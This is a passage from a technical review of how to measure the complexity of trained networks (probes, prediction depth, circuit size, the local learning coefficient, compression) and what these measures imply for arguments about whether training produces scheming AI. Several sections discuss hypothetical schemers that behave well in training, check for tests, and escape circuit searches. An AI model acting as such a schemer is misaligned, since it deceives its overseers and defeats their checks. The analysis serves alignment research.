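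Real encryption can defeat far stronger probes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of intercepted messages. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the encrypted messages contain as much information about an opponent's plans as the originals do, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anybody else.

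Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors that an observer can use. V might contain all linear probes, for example. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average number of bits per label that any predictor in V needs to encode Y when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the same number when it sees nothing. The *usable information* that X holds about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

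If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information, and no processing of X can increase it. With a limited V, processing can create usable information, as decryption does. For linear probes, the 20 raw bits contain no usable information about their parity, and the single late activation contains one bit.

Usable information is defined for an observer who already has the best predictor in V, whereas the length of the online code also depends on how many labels it takes to find that predictor. In the earlier worked example, the final probes for concepts A and B both needed 0.10 bits per label. If V contains no better probes, the two concepts have the same usable information, although B's labels took more than twice as many bits to send.

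### Tracking readout from layer to layer

If a property is unreadable at one layer and readable at a later one, the layers in between must have made it readable. Using the same kind of probe at every layer gives a rough measure of this computation. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses such probes on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict how many more tokens (pieces of words) it will write as it solves school maths problems. The probes' error is high in the early layers, falls mostly during the middle third of the network, and levels off at around 80 tokens. The model's estimate of its remaining length is therefore largely in place by the middle layers.

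Layers discard information as well as add it. A deep layer might add information about a word's context but lose some about which word it is, and so look no better than the word embeddings, the network's context-free starting point. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes conditional probing, a method from earlier work by Hewitt and colleagues that compares a probe on the embeddings with a probe on the embeddings and the deep layer together. By this method, deeper layers add more than separate probes had suggested.

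Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how early the network's final answer for an image can be read from its activations. After each layer, they found the 30 training images with the most similar activations and took their most common label as the layer's guess. An image's *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which every guess matches the network's final answer.

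Prediction depth was consistent across random seeds and fairly consistent across different kinds of network. On average, networks learned images with a low prediction depth earlier in training and were more confident about them (the correlation between depth and confidence margin was −0.70). Baldock and colleagues also trained a network after giving 40% of the training images random labels. The early layers grouped these images by what they really showed. Only later layers produced the memorised labels, so the network needed more layers to handle these exceptions than to apply the general rule.

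Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, tested whether prediction depth also shows which of two cues a network will use. They stacked two images, one above the other. During training, both images predicted the label perfectly, so a network could rely on either. At test time they blanked out the top one. The numbers in brackets in this table are the average prediction depth of each kind of image in an 18-layer network.

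| Top image | Bottom image | Accuracy without the top image |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Handwritten 0s and 1s (2.2) | Coats and dresses (3.9) | 50.75% |
| Photos of aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Handwritten 0s and 1s (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Photos of aeroplanes and cars (6.8) | Handwritten 0s and 1s (2.2) | 99.5% |
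| Japanese characters with a white patch marking one class (1.1) | Handwritten 0s and 1s (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network relied on the bottom image when the top one had the higher depth, and mostly ignored it when the top one had the lower depth, although the result in the last row varied by about 20 points between runs. This resembles what Lovering and colleagues found with extractability, but there are only six combinations. Networks also learn low-depth images fastest, so we can't tell from these results whether depth itself matters or just goes along with speed of learning.

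### The complexity of 10,000 visual features

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, applied usable information to individual features. They trained ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, and used a dictionary method to extract 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer. They then measured how well linear probes could read each feature from the earlier layers. A feature's complexity is

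K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z),

where f_ℓ(x) is the activations at layer ℓ for image x, z is the feature's value, and the sum runs over n layers. If a feature is readable almost from the start, K is low. If it only becomes readable at the end, K is high.

Two networks can compute the same function and have different values of K. In the five-layer network that computes parity by combining bits in pairs, a linear probe gets no information about the parity from the first four layers and one bit from the fifth, so K is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Another five-layer network might compute the parity in its first layer, with 20 units, and copy the result forward, which would make K 0. A probe on the last layer would read the parity equally easily in both networks.

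In ResNet50, the simple features included sky, sea, straight lines and watermarks, and the complex ones included ears, whiskers and insect legs. The network mostly copied simple features forward unchanged once it had computed them, but built complex ones up gradually over many layers. Complex features also tended to become readable later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5.

Fel and colleagues also estimated how much each feature contributed to the network's decisions. After the first pass through the training data, important features were no simpler than others, but after 90 passes the important ones were mostly simple. The most important 1% also became simpler over the later part of training, which they interpret as the network learning shorter ways to compute the features it uses most. If that's right, it is evidence that training favours computations that finish early, at least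 in this network.

However, K measures computation only if each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. Otherwise it overestimates complexity, as it would for the French text hidden behind a random bit. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption clearly fails early in training. Some of the apparent simplification could therefore come from the network storing the same features in a more readable form.

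### Counting the parts of a circuit

Depth doesn't measure how much of each layer a computation uses. A more direct measure of complexity is the size of the *circuit*, the smallest set of a network's parts that can still produce a behaviour when researchers disable the rest. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) points out that a probe can read features the network never uses, whereas a circuit search selects the operations that produce the output.

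Circuits in ordinary networks are usually large and tangled. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the fewest nodes (neurons and similar small units) that kept the error below a fixed level while every other node was frozen at its average value. They measured the size of the circuit by its number of *edges*, the nonzero weights that connect these nodes.

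At the same error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that distinction to the end of the string. A circuit that decides how many brackets should close a list had 7 nodes and 4 edges. It averages the number of open brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on very long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, which suggests that the circuit captured something real.

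Still, a 16-fold gap between two kinds of model means that the number of edges depends on the model as well as the behaviour. The share of a model that a circuit uses also varies between models. In the Pythia family of language models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits that use 30.9% of the connections in the 70-million-parameter model but 2.8% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Circuit sizes are therefore easiest to compare within one network, at the same required performance.

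Sparse models also need much more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, 100 to 1,000 times as much by Gao and colleagues' estimate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that it is still hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Special training may not always be necessary, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary language models give circuits about as sparse as those built from dictionary features.

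A bigger worry is that the search may find a small circuit that the network doesn't really use. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeats the main experiment and also finds smaller circuits in sparse models on two of its three tasks. But it then prunes a model for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". How the nodes are disabled matters just as much. Setting them to zero gave circuits of about 10 nodes for the pronoun task, while setting them to their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, gave about 100.

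Rankings by circuit size may be more robust than the sizes themselves. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared three training histories using three definitions of a circuit. Two circuits could seem to overlap a lot or hardly at all, depending on the comparison method. But the ranking of the three histories by circuit size held up when they repeated the extraction under one definition, and when they represented attention differently under the other two.

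### Short to state, costly to act on

The simplicity argument is about how briefly a network can specify its goal, and the speed argument is about how much computation it does to act on that goal. Suppose researchers find, before training Carlsmith's coin-collecting model on coins, that a probe needs fewer bits for "hydrogen" than for "gold coin". The deceptive goal is then simpler by readout complexity. But a model with the hydrogen goal also needs the extra reasoning described in the speed argument, so the deceptive goal may well require more computation, as measured by prediction depth or circuit size.

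These results would be consistent with each other, just as parity is easy to read out and still depends on all 20 bits. But they would leave open which model training is more likely to produce.

Circuit size and depth can also give conflicting measures of complexity. A language model applies the same weights at every word, so the bracket circuit has four edges however long the list is, although the model does more work on a longer one. Counting edges is therefore closer to measuring Carlsmith's parameter simplicity than to measuring speed, and depth is the better guide to speed. If a schemer checked for signs of a test in parallel with its main task, the check would add edges but not necessarily layers.

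The extra complexity would also depend on what the model already computes. A capable model may need to recognise tests or predict its developers' actions for other reasons. A schemer would then only need extra complexity to connect these abilities to its goal. Sheng and Fu measured something similar for proofs that combine several logical rules. They counted the parts of each combined circuit that were not in the circuits for the individual rules. In a sparse model, disabling these extra parts made the model worse at combined proofs but left it mostly able to apply each rule separately. The same method could in principle estimate how much complexity deceptive reasoning adds to a model.

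That would be a much bigger job than closing a string. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's 2025 forum post announcing the OpenAI work, presumed that circuitry for a model's high-level goals involves a lot more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones on narrow topics, such as deception or goal-seeking.

The choice of inputs would matter a great deal. A schemer behaves like an aligned model on its training tasks, so a search for the smallest circuit that reproduces this behaviour might leave out the scheming. The forum post on unfaithful circuits describes a similar failure. Its experiment pruned a model using only sentences about one man and one woman, where a shortcut gives the right pronoun. On sentences about two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned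 circuits were almost always wrong. Pruning had kept the shortcut and removed the computation the model needed for these other sentences. To measure the complexity of a deceptive goal, researchers would have to include inputs on which the schemer stops behaving well, and they may not know which inputs those are.

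## The local learning coefficient

Probes and circuit searches examine one property or behaviour at a time, using labels or inputs that researchers supply. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures the complexity of all of a trained network's parameters together. It depends on how precisely someone would have to set those parameters to keep the network's *loss*, the error that training reduces, close to its current value. A network that needs less precision counts as simpler.

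The LLC comes from *singular learning theory* (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory covers models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

### Why parameter counts and curvature fail

The classical complexity penalty of (k/2) log n for a model with k parameters and n observations holds only for *regular* models. In a regular model, different parameter settings always give different predictions, and moving the parameters in any direction changes the predictions at a nonzero rate. Neural networks are *singular*, meaning not regular.

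Suppose a network with two weights computes y = w₂w₁x, and the right answer is y = 6x. The weights 2 and 3 solve the task, but so do 1 and 6, or 12 and 0.5. The network has two parameters, but only their product matters, so the weights can move along a curve of solutions without changing the output. Larger networks have many more such freedoms. For example, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

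An alternative is to measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around the solution. The usual formula uses the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and adds half the logarithm of its determinant to the penalty. If moving the weights in some direction doesn't change the loss, the curvature in that direction is zero, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Leaving out the flat directions removes the infinity, but the remaining curvature can still differ between weights that compute the same function. For example, if the loss is (w₁w₂ − 6)², the curvature across the valley of solutions is 26 at the weights 2 and 3, and 288.5 at 12 and 0.5, which is about 11 times higher.

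### The volume law

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's theory to a single trained network. Let w* be a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, m is a whole number called the *multiplicity*, and c is a constant. The lower λ is, the more slowly the volume shrinks.

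If the loss is w², the settings with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. The loss w₁²w₂² arises in the two-weight network when the right answer is always zero. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area is 2√ε (2 + log 1/ε). λ is 1/2 because of the factor √ε, and m is 2 because the logarithm appears to the first power.

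This table shows the share of the interval or square from −1 to 1 that stays within each tolerance:

| Loss | λ | m | Share with loss below 0.01 | Share with loss below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 31.6% | 10% |
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | 1/2 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | 33.0% | 5.6% |

The LLC also has a meaning in bits. It takes −log₂ s bits to specify a region that occupies a share s of the space, so when m is 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

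For more complicated losses, we change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂)⋯. This change also multiplies volumes by a factor u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂)⋯. Then λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that share it. For example, in polar coordinates w₁² + w₂² becomes r² and areas pick up a factor of r, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A theorem in algebraic geometry guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them for a real network is usually infeasible.

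With d parameters, λ is at most d/2, and it equals d/2 in regular models. The two-weight network has a λ of 1/2, half the regular value. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models, uses a penalty of (d/2) log n, which Rao calculates in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* is too high by (d/2 − λ) log n. In a regression of rank r, λ is r/2, so with 100 parameters and a rank of 5, λ is 2.5 rather than 50.

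*The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* shows that curvature still limits λ. Each direction with positive curvature adds 1/2 to λ. A direction with no curvature adds between 0 and 1/4, because the loss near a minimum can grow no faster than a fourth power along it. If 200 of a network's 1,000 directions are curved, λ is between 100 and 300. Second derivatives alone cannot narrow this range, since they are zero at the minimum both for a loss of w⁴, which adds 1/4, and for a weight the network never uses, which adds 0.

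### Why a Bayesian learner prefers a lower LLC

SLT describes a *Bayesian learner*, which starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings, called the prior, and reweights each setting by how well it predicts the data. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*. After n examples, the posterior weight of a region is proportional to

Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw,

where L is the average loss per example and φ is the prior. The *free energy* is F = −log Z, so a region with lower free energy has more posterior weight. Watanabe proved that around a minimum w*, when n is large,

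F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n,

plus terms that grow more slowly.

The volume law explains the second term. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing to the integral. The remaining settings have a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n. For a regular model, the term is the classical (d/2) log n.

Suppose solution A has an LLC of 10 and solution B an LLC of 12. If their losses are equal, then after 10,000 examples the posterior favours A by a factor of about 10,000², or 100 million. If B's loss is instead lower by 0.001 per example, B's log posterior relative to A gains 10 from the better fit but loses 2 log 10,000 ≈ 18.4 from the higher complexity, so the posterior still favours A by a factor of about 4,500. With 100,000 examples, B gains 100 and loses 23, and the posterior strongly favours B.

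This makes precise Hubinger's suggestion to count parameter settings rather than functions. If an aligned model and a schemer reach the same training loss, a Bayesian learner with enough data will favour the one with the lower LLC.

It is hard to know how much data is enough, because the formula leaves out the constant c, which can matter more than λ. With a million examples, a difference of 1 in λ changes the volume by a factor of a million, but making a region just 1% wider in each of 2,000 directions multiplies its volume by more than 400 million. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* similarly warns that, because networks have so many dimensions, the errors at realistic amounts of data could be very large, even exponential in something like the number of parameters.

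### Estimating it in a real network

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by letting the weights jiggle around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises. The procedure, based on *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), is as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, and move the weights by

   Δw = (η/2) [−nβ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + noise,

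   where η is the step size and the noise is random with variance η.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off.
4. Average the loss over the remaining steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

The estimate is therefore

λ̂ = nβ [average of L(w) − L(w*)].

Over a long run, the weights spend time at each setting in proportion to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). When γ = 0, the average of nβL(w) is exactly 1/2 for the loss L(w) = w² and exactly 1/4 for L(w) = w⁴, which match the values from the volume law.

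The larger the product of the sample size n and the *inverse temperature* β, the closer the weights stay to the bottom of the valley. The standard choice is β = 1/log n, for which Watanabe proved that the average matches the free energy to leading order. The *localisation strength* γ pulls the weights back towards w*, so that they don't drift along a flat valley into a different solution.

These settings affect the estimate. Suppose the loss along one direction is 0.001w². By the volume law, that direction adds 1/2 to the coefficient, however shallow it is. With n = 10,000 and γ = 1, its estimated contribution is only 0.34. Raising γ to 100 reduces that to 0.01, while keeping γ at 1 and using a million examples raises it to 0.50. At realistic settings, then, the estimator counts weakly curved directions only partially.

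Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the weights don't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the process becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or diverges. Estimates can be negative when w* isn't at a minimum or when the weights move to a region with lower loss. A stronger pull back to w* can keep the weights from moving away, but if the pull is too strong, it outweighs the effect of the data.

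### How well the estimator works

Checking the estimator requires a network whose true LLC is known. The best available case is the *deep linear network*, which multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices with no ReLU or similar function between them. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but its loss has complicated valleys like those of the two-weight network. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for its learning coefficient. Under this formula, networks with more layers tend to have lower coefficients, even though they have more parameters.

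Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with the formula on hundreds of randomly generated networks with roughly 1,000 to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. They had to tune the settings separately for each size, and some runs diverged. The formula gives the lowest LLC among all perfect solutions, but they estimated the LLC of one random solution, so the comparison assumes the two values are close.

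In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) also tested a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. They compared SGLD, which uses small batches of data, with an older and more reliable sampling method that uses the whole dataset at every step. The results agreed almost exactly for datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. With suitable adjustments, the estimate also stayed the same when they rescaled weights without changing the function, whereas curvature changes under such rescaling.

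Exact values for ordinary networks are scarce. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) proves upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, where the hidden units use swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, and the correct output is always zero. The bound comes from counting terms in the series expansion of swish, up to one for each of the two output weights. Each term uses up as many input weights as its power of x. The first term has power 1 and uses one of the two input weights, and the other covers half of the second term, which has power 2. The count is therefore 1.5, and λ is at most half of that, 0.75, compared with 2 for a regular model with four parameters. For networks with a single input, Kurumadani's bound matches the values already known. With two or more inputs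 it is sometimes too high, so an estimate below the bound could still be wrong.

For other networks, researchers can only compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier on small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not distinguish those networks, but the LLC could. Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates only between models that share a set-up, changing one factor at a time.

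### One component, or one kind of data

The LLC of a whole network might reveal little about a goal that occupies a small part of it. But researchers can measure the LLC of a single component, such as an attention head, by freezing every weight outside it. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes this measurement as the amount of slack the component has in the current solution. Kurumadani recounts that earlier work by Wang and colleagues used such "refined" LLCs to follow how attention heads specialise during training.

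The LLCs of a network's components don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the two-weight network that computes 6x, freezing either weight leaves the other with an LLC of 1/2, because the frozen weight can't change to compensate. These add up to 1, but the whole network's LLC is 1/2. If the correct output is always zero and both weights are zero, freezing either weight means the other has no effect on the output, so each has an LLC of 0, while the whole network's LLC is still 1/2. A refined LLC for a "goal component" would therefore depend heavily on where researchers drew the component's boundary.

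Researchers can also change the data, because the loss is an average over some set of inputs. If a few weights handle only French text, an LLC measured on English text will not count them, since changing them doesn't affect the loss. The estimator assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. A network trained on a broad mixture of text need not be at a minimum for any one part of it, and the estimate may then be negative.

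Wang and Murfet combine the two ideas by calculating how a component's slack would change if the training data contained slightly more of a particular example. In a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, this picked out the text most closely connected with the *induction circuit*, which continues a repeated phrase by looking up what came next the last time. The circuit hardly formed when they retrained the model with that text left out of the loss, and it formed sooner when they gave the text four times its usual weight. This is good evidence that component-level measurements can isolate a real mechanism, though a much simpler one than a goal.

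### Does a lower LLC mean a simpler function?

Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. A low LLC means many parameter settings give nearly the same loss, but the function they compute may not be simple in any ordinary sense, since that depends on how the model maps parameters to functions.

The post's example is a degree-four polynomial with 15 parameters, in which the coefficient of xᵏ is the product of k + 1 of them. Skalse argues that a Bayesian learner would prefer x⁴ to simpler curves such as x², because more parameters can vary around it without effect. The example doesn't quite work, because every solution has the same λ of 5/2 if the data determine the whole polynomial. There are then five coefficients to fix, and each adds 1/2.

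The general point survives, however, and Lau and colleagues give a cleaner example of it. Let a model have one parameter w between 0 and 1 and compute

f(x) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a very simple function and f₂ is a long random table of answers. When f₁ is the right answer, w has to be 1, the loss rises quadratically around that point, and λ is 1/2. When f₂ is the right answer, w has to be 0, the loss rises only as w¹⁶, and λ is 1/16. The random table counts as simpler. They accept that the LLC measures how hard something is for a particular model to implement, and that using it alone to explain why networks prefer simple functions would be tautological. Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity" has the same flaw.

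In the discussion below Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the LLC paper, said that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data *can* generalise, but doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular do so on real tasks. He also agreed that some popular accounts had given readers the wrong impression. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that λ does depend on how the model maps parameters to functions, and that Watanabe proved a Bayesian learner's expected error on new data is about λ/n. This result is a prediction about generalisation, but it holds only for very large n and for new data from the same source as the training data.

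Skalse also doubts that results about infinite data apply much in practice. Murfet thinks experiments should settle this, and says the free energy formula has worked surprisingly well on small models with modest amounts of data. Skalse does think low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, which narrows the disagreement, but the theory doesn't prove it. For the simplicity argument, this means that a measured LLC could help predict which solution a given network will learn, but we can't infer a goal's LLC just from its having a short description in English.

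### From volume to program length

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tries to connect the volume of parameter space to the length of computer programs (AIT is algorithmic information theory, the theory behind Kolmogorov complexity). Let C be −log₂ of the share of parameter space in which the network's log-probabilities stay within ε bits of those at w* on every possible input. Then a Bayesian learner's total expected error over N examples, in bits, is at most

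C + Nε + the total error of w* itself.

This resembles the two-part code, with C as the length of the hypothesis's description. Unlike the standard results in SLT, the bound doesn't assume that new examples resemble the old ones.

The difference between the LLC and C matters for deception. The LLC uses the average loss on the training data, so parameters that only affect what a schemer does after training add nothing to it. Parameters that keep that behaviour switched off during training do add to it, because changing them to let the behaviour through would raise the loss. C covers every possible input, so it includes both kinds of parameters.

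A similar bound, with program length in place of C, holds for a learner that uses computer programs with limited memory and running time. Bushnaq asks whether this learner and the neural network are roughly interchangeable, as two programming languages are. One direction seems likely, since a program can simulate a network. The other requires every short program to take up a fairly large share of the network's parameter space. Bushnaq expects this to fail for some architectures and has not managed to prove it for transformers, the networks behind current language models, even when they can reason step by step. If it fails for a network, a goal could have a short program and still be complex for that network.

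Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, embed the codes of Turing machines, an idealised kind of computer, in a smooth space of "noisy" codes. They show that the geometry around a machine's code reflects the machine's internal structure, so two programs of the same length could have different geometry.

### Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner

The free energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, but developers train networks with SGD, and a full Bayesian calculation is not feasible for a large network. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed the relationship between SGD and Bayesian learning as an open problem. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) still notes that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters under the posterior, although it describes SLT as a useful guide to how structure develops in networks. *Langevin dynamics along the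 zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the geometry of singularities explains how SGD moves among parameter settings with nearly minimal loss.

*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) offers a partial answer. It models the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous material, like water seeping through rock, in which the LLC affects how easily the weights can move. It shows that if SGD settles into a steady state within some region, its distribution there is the Bayesian posterior modified to put more weight on places SGD can reach easily. The analysis assumes large batches and doesn't cover which region SGD enters first, which may matter most for whether a model ends up aligned.

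Wang and Murfet tested the connection more directly by training small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. They left out every badly nested string that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so two rules fit the training data perfectly. One checks the nesting, while the other, like a substitute goal, just checks that the two counts match. Only networks that check the nesting classify the excluded strings correctly. With the original training data, most networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the excluded strings was 31%.

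Wang and Murfet then looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other, using only strings on which both rules agree. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of the nesting networks but barely affected the LLC of the counting networks. When they trained 100 new networks on data with more of these strings, all 100 learned to count, and accuracy on the excluded strings fell to 0.4%.

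They designed a second set of strings to raise the LLC of the counting rule. The strings instead lowered the LLC of both kinds of network, but more so for nesting. The gap therefore moved in favour of nesting as intended, and average accuracy rose to 49.7%.

The change in LLC predicted the direction of the shift both times, which is the best evidence so far that the LLC helps determine which of two equally good solutions SGD finds. But the added strings changed other things besides the LLC, and may have made one rule quicker to learn. Wang and Murfet call the link between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

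## How far a trained network can be compressed

Researchers can estimate the LLC of a large language model, but nobody knows its true value, so they need another way to test the estimates. One check is to round the network's weights and measure how much the loss rises. The wider the region of low loss around the weights, the more coarsely researchers can round them without raising the loss much.

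To turn this into a measure of complexity, researchers choose a *loss tolerance*, written ε, and compress the network harder and harder until its loss has risen by that amount. The more compression it withstands, the simpler it is. There are four common ways to do this:

- *Quantisation* rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values.
- *Pruning* sets some weights to zero, or removes whole parts such as attention heads.
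- *Factorisation* replaces a large matrix of weights with a product of smaller ones.
- Adding random noise to the weights doesn't shrink the network, but it shows how precisely someone would have to store them.

### From volume to bits per weight

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this procedure to the LLC in two steps. The first is a theorem about two-part codes. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of hypotheses, chosen so that everything the network could compute lies close to one of them. The code for each hypothesis has length

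log (volume of all parameter settings / volume of settings close to this hypothesis).

A hypothesis that many parameter settings implement therefore has a short code. A longer list lets the sender pick a hypothesis that fits better, but it also makes each hypothesis more expensive to send. The best compromise is for "close" to mean within about 1/n, where n is the number of data points. By the volume law, the volume of settings that close is roughly n^(−λ), so the code's *redundancy*, the extra length compared with a code built on the true distribution, is

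R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a term that stays bounded,

where m is the multiplicity. For a regular model with d parameters, this becomes the classical penalty. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that data points are independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the second assumption a severe weakness for language, although they think it is reasonable to treat separate chunks of text as independent.

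The second step, from this code to actual quantisation, is less formal. Suppose researchers round each weight to a grid with spacing h. The weights that round to the same point fill a small cube of volume h^d. If the cube is to fit inside the region where the loss stays within ε, its volume can't be larger than the region's, which is about ε^λ. The grid has about 1/h values per weight, so the number of bits needed for each weight is about

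b = (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

With a tolerance of 1/1,024, a model needs about 10λ/d bits per weight, where λ is the learning coefficient and d is the number of weights. A regular model has λ = d/2 and needs 5 bits per weight, while a singular model with λ = d/8 needs only 1.25.

However, a cube can have a smaller volume than a long, thin valley and still extend past the valley's sides. The formula also leaves out the constant c in the volume law.

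### Experiments on Pythia

Urdshals and colleagues tested the prediction on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. They set the tolerance at 0.5 because the loss curves bend at about that point. If the loss is in nats, this tolerance is large enough to let the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token fall by 39%. Other tolerances gave similar patterns.

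| Method | What happened as the estimated LLC rose |
|---|---|
| Quantisation, with the range of values chosen to minimise the loss | The model needed more bits, and a straight line fitted selected checkpoints with an R² of at least 0.98 |
| Quantisation, with the range set by the largest weight | The model needed more bits, but straight lines fitted less well |
| Factorisation | The model mostly needed to keep more parameters, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model levelled off late in training |
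| Noise in proportion to each weight | The model mostly tolerated less noise |
| Noise of the same size for every weight | There was no simple pattern, perhaps because the weights change in size during training |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | The curves were too uneven for a comparison |

An R² of 0.98 means that the line accounts for 98% of the variation, but only among the checkpoints that Urdshals and colleagues included in the fits. Each fit compares a model only with itself at other points in training.

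The formula does much worse at predicting how many bits a model needs. The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, an LLC of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives about 0.00000007 bits per weight, but the quantisation scheme uses at least 2. The constant that the formula leaves out could account for much of the gap. Urdshals and colleagues also list the small LLC estimates among the problems with current methods, and they compare estimates only within a model, with the sampling settings fixed.

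A bigger problem for the argument about goals is that the LLC estimate and the number of bits the model needs both rise fairly steadily during training for all but the smallest models. Plots of compressibility against training step look much like the plots against the LLC, and almost anything that grows steadily during training would show a similar correlation. To compare an aligned model with a schemer, we would need to know whether the measures agree about two different solutions with the same loss, which the Pythia experiments don't test.

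The tolerance also applies to the average loss over ordinary text. If a behaviour affects one token in 100,000, compression could raise the loss on those tokens by 10 nats and raise the average by only 0.0001. A network could lose such a behaviour entirely long before reaching the threshold, so the test is almost useless for measuring how complex a rare behaviour is.

### Compressing a network as it learns a rule

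Some small networks learn two solutions, at different points in training, that both fit the training data. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples while failing on new ones. Much later in training, it suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly too. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) measured complexity throughout this process in transformers with one or two layers. The networks learned to add, subtract, multiply or divide modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113) from 20% or 30% of the 12,769 possible problems.

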